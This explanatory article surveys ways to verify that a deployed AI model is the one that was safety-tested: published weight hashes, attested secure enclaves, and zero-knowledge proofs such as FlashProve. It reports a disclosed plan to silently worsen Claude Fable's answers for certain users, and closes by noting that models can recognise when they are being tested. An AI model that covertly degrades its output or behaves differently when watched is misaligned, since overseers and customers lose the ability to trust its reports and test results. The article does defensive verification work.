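The company may have changed the model's weights after testing it. For example, xAI tested a "near-final" version of Grok 4 Fast. A company can also serve a compressed copy, which stores each weight as a less precise number and costs less to run. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a compressed copy of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model got 51% of general-knowledge questions right. The uncompressed model got 59%, but the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

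A company can also change a model's behavior without changing its original weights, by adding hidden instructions to each conversation or switching off a filter that blocked dangerous answers during the test. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed a plan of this kind in the system card for Claude Fable. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. It might alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or add a small set of extra weights. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system so that Fable visibly hands such requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. The public knew about the plan only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a secret change that affected only a few customers would be very hard to detect.

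Some changes are ordinary updates that developers don't announce. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026), formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out that the "Model 4.5" a customer uses today may not be the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now normally identify the exact version of every component.

Someone other than the developer may be responsible for a switch. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the examples of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who tampers with the replies.

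### A fingerprint for the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of its model's weights, which commits it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. A processor that hashes a gigabyte per second would need only about seven minutes for a 400-gigabyte model.

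Outsiders can't tell from a published hash which weights the company's servers are using. Someone with access has to hash those weights and compare the result with the published hash, and everyone else has to trust that person.

Tang suggests a way to check later. The company would include a hash of each version in its name and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output. It would also deposit an identical copy with someone else, to be made public on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once more dangerous models were already public. Anyone could then check the copy's hash against the name and repeat the original tests. A company that had lied would expect to be exposed, but it might have years to profit before then.

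A hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed. A company gets a new hash whether it corrects one number or replaces the whole model, so someone still has to decide which changes require a new test.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can show what a server is currently running. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a trusted execution environment, or enclave, as an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its data in memory. It is meant to protect the data even if someone has taken over the rest of the machine. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the result with a secret key that nobody can extract. This signed certificate is called an attestation. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that customers can check it before they send a prompt and auditors can review it later.

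Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the program that will run them.
2. An enclave starts, and its chip signs a statement of which software it loaded. The company and the auditor check the signature.
3. The company sends its model to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read the other's files.
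4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test and calculates a single score.
5. The enclave adds a signed record to a public log, linking the two hashes to the score.
6. When a customer uses the model, an enclave hashes it again and refuses to run it if the hash doesn't match the record. Each reply comes with a signed link to the test score.

The last step connects the tested model to the one in use. The method also allows for compression, because an enclave can certify that it made a compressed copy from a particular original, though not that the copy is as safe as the original.

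In the researchers' prototype, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), a 48-fold difference. Most of the difference arose because the enclave could use only general-purpose processors, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. The researchers think a version that used suitable GPUs might cost as little as five times the ordinary price. Even at the prototype's price, a safety test of ten million tokens would cost only $580, but the expense matters much more for a company that serves every customer this way.

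Users still have to trust the company that made the hardware, which was Amazon in this case. The design can also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited an AI service that Meta had built for WhatsApp on secure hardware. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes how an attacker could have connected fake devices and read users' messages from protected memory while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta has fixed this. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware so that people can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model.

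### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced a reply without relying on a chip maker. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which serves the same purpose as a hash. For each reply, it runs a program on the weights, the prompt and the reply to produce a proof that those weights generated that reply. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and learns nothing else about the weights.

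The customer can't repeat the model's billions of calculations, so the proof has to reveal cheating another way. Very roughly, the provider records the calculations in a code that spreads any error across much of the record, then seals the record with hashes. The customer's software checks the record at a few places the provider can't choose. If one false step corrupted half of the record, 40 random checks would all miss it less than once in a trillion attempts. The provider also mixes in random numbers so that the checked places reveal nothing about the weights.

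Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The provider does most of the computation, since proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it.

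This is still a big improvement. Academic researchers had already used zero-knowledge proofs to certify models' test results, but Schnabl and colleagues judged in 2025 that such proofs were orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. The only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). At the speeds listed in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve needs about a minute for a single request of that length, and less per request when it proves 24 together. But it can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 words, which is far too few for a test in which an agent works for hours.

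An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies instead of all of them, because FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has replied. The engineers in Gujarat similarly repeated a random 20% of readings. Suppose a company secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of requests. If the auditor picked 50 replies at random, there would be a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) that at least one came from the cheaper model, and the company couldn't produce a valid proof for that reply. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to 9% to the company's GPU time.

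Customers would have to trust FlashProve's software. Constantin reports that Claude helped build it and that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that the program Lean can check. These guarantees apply to a slow version of the reply-checking software. The fast version, which people would normally use, gave the same results on every test. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean proofs and its working code all describe exactly the same system. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates FlashProve's proofs either. A bug there shouldn't allow a false proof to pass, but it could leak information about the weights.

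The three methods would not all reveal the same changes:

| Change after the test | Published hash of the weights | Enclave with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or compressed weights | Only if someone with access checks | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden instructions | No | Yes, if the attestation covers them | Only if the customer can see the whole input |
| Removed filter | No | Yes, if the attestation covers the filter | No, if the proof covers only the model |

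If Anthropic had made Fable's answers worse by adjusting the model's internal calculations or adding weights, it could not have proved that the original model wrote them. The proof might still have passed if Anthropic had altered the prompt instead.

### Do companies use these proofs?

No frontier company is known to attach such a proof to a safety claim about a model it sells. Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's model, whose weights anyone can download, and described the work as "intermediate progress".

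Google has let outside evaluators test one of its Gemini models in a secure hardware enclave, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google couldn't see the questions, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators were the auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried the same software with GPT-2 and public questions, so neither had any secrets at risk.

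The pilot was mainly meant to stop developers from training models on the test questions. Isaac and colleagues do not mention any check that customers receive the tested model. To add one, Google could publish the hash of the model in the enclave and run its public service in enclaves that attest to the same hash. Leading AI companies are already exploring attested services, though to protect customers' privacy. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing a service in which only attested software can read a customer's prompt, and that Anthropic has published a white paper on the idea.

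Besides cost, companies have reason to hesitate because they can't later deny replies they have signed. Schnabl and colleagues point out that a customer could show a regulator a signed reply as evidence that an audit had missed something. The states suing OpenAI would presumably like such evidence too. An honest company might accept this risk if a large customer insisted. People who run rankings could also require proofs. If LMArena had done so, it could have shown that the Llama 4 variant Meta submitted was not the version Meta released.

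### What a matching model leaves open

A proof of identity does not show that anyone measured the model's safety properly. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what a safety test measured and which claims that measurement supports. A company could ask its model ten easy questions and use FlashProve to prove that the model on sale gave ten harmless replies, but a customer would still know very little about how the model responds to a determined attacker.

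Proofs about the model on sale also don't cover models that a company uses internally before release. These models may pose some of the most severe risks, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). For example, most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.
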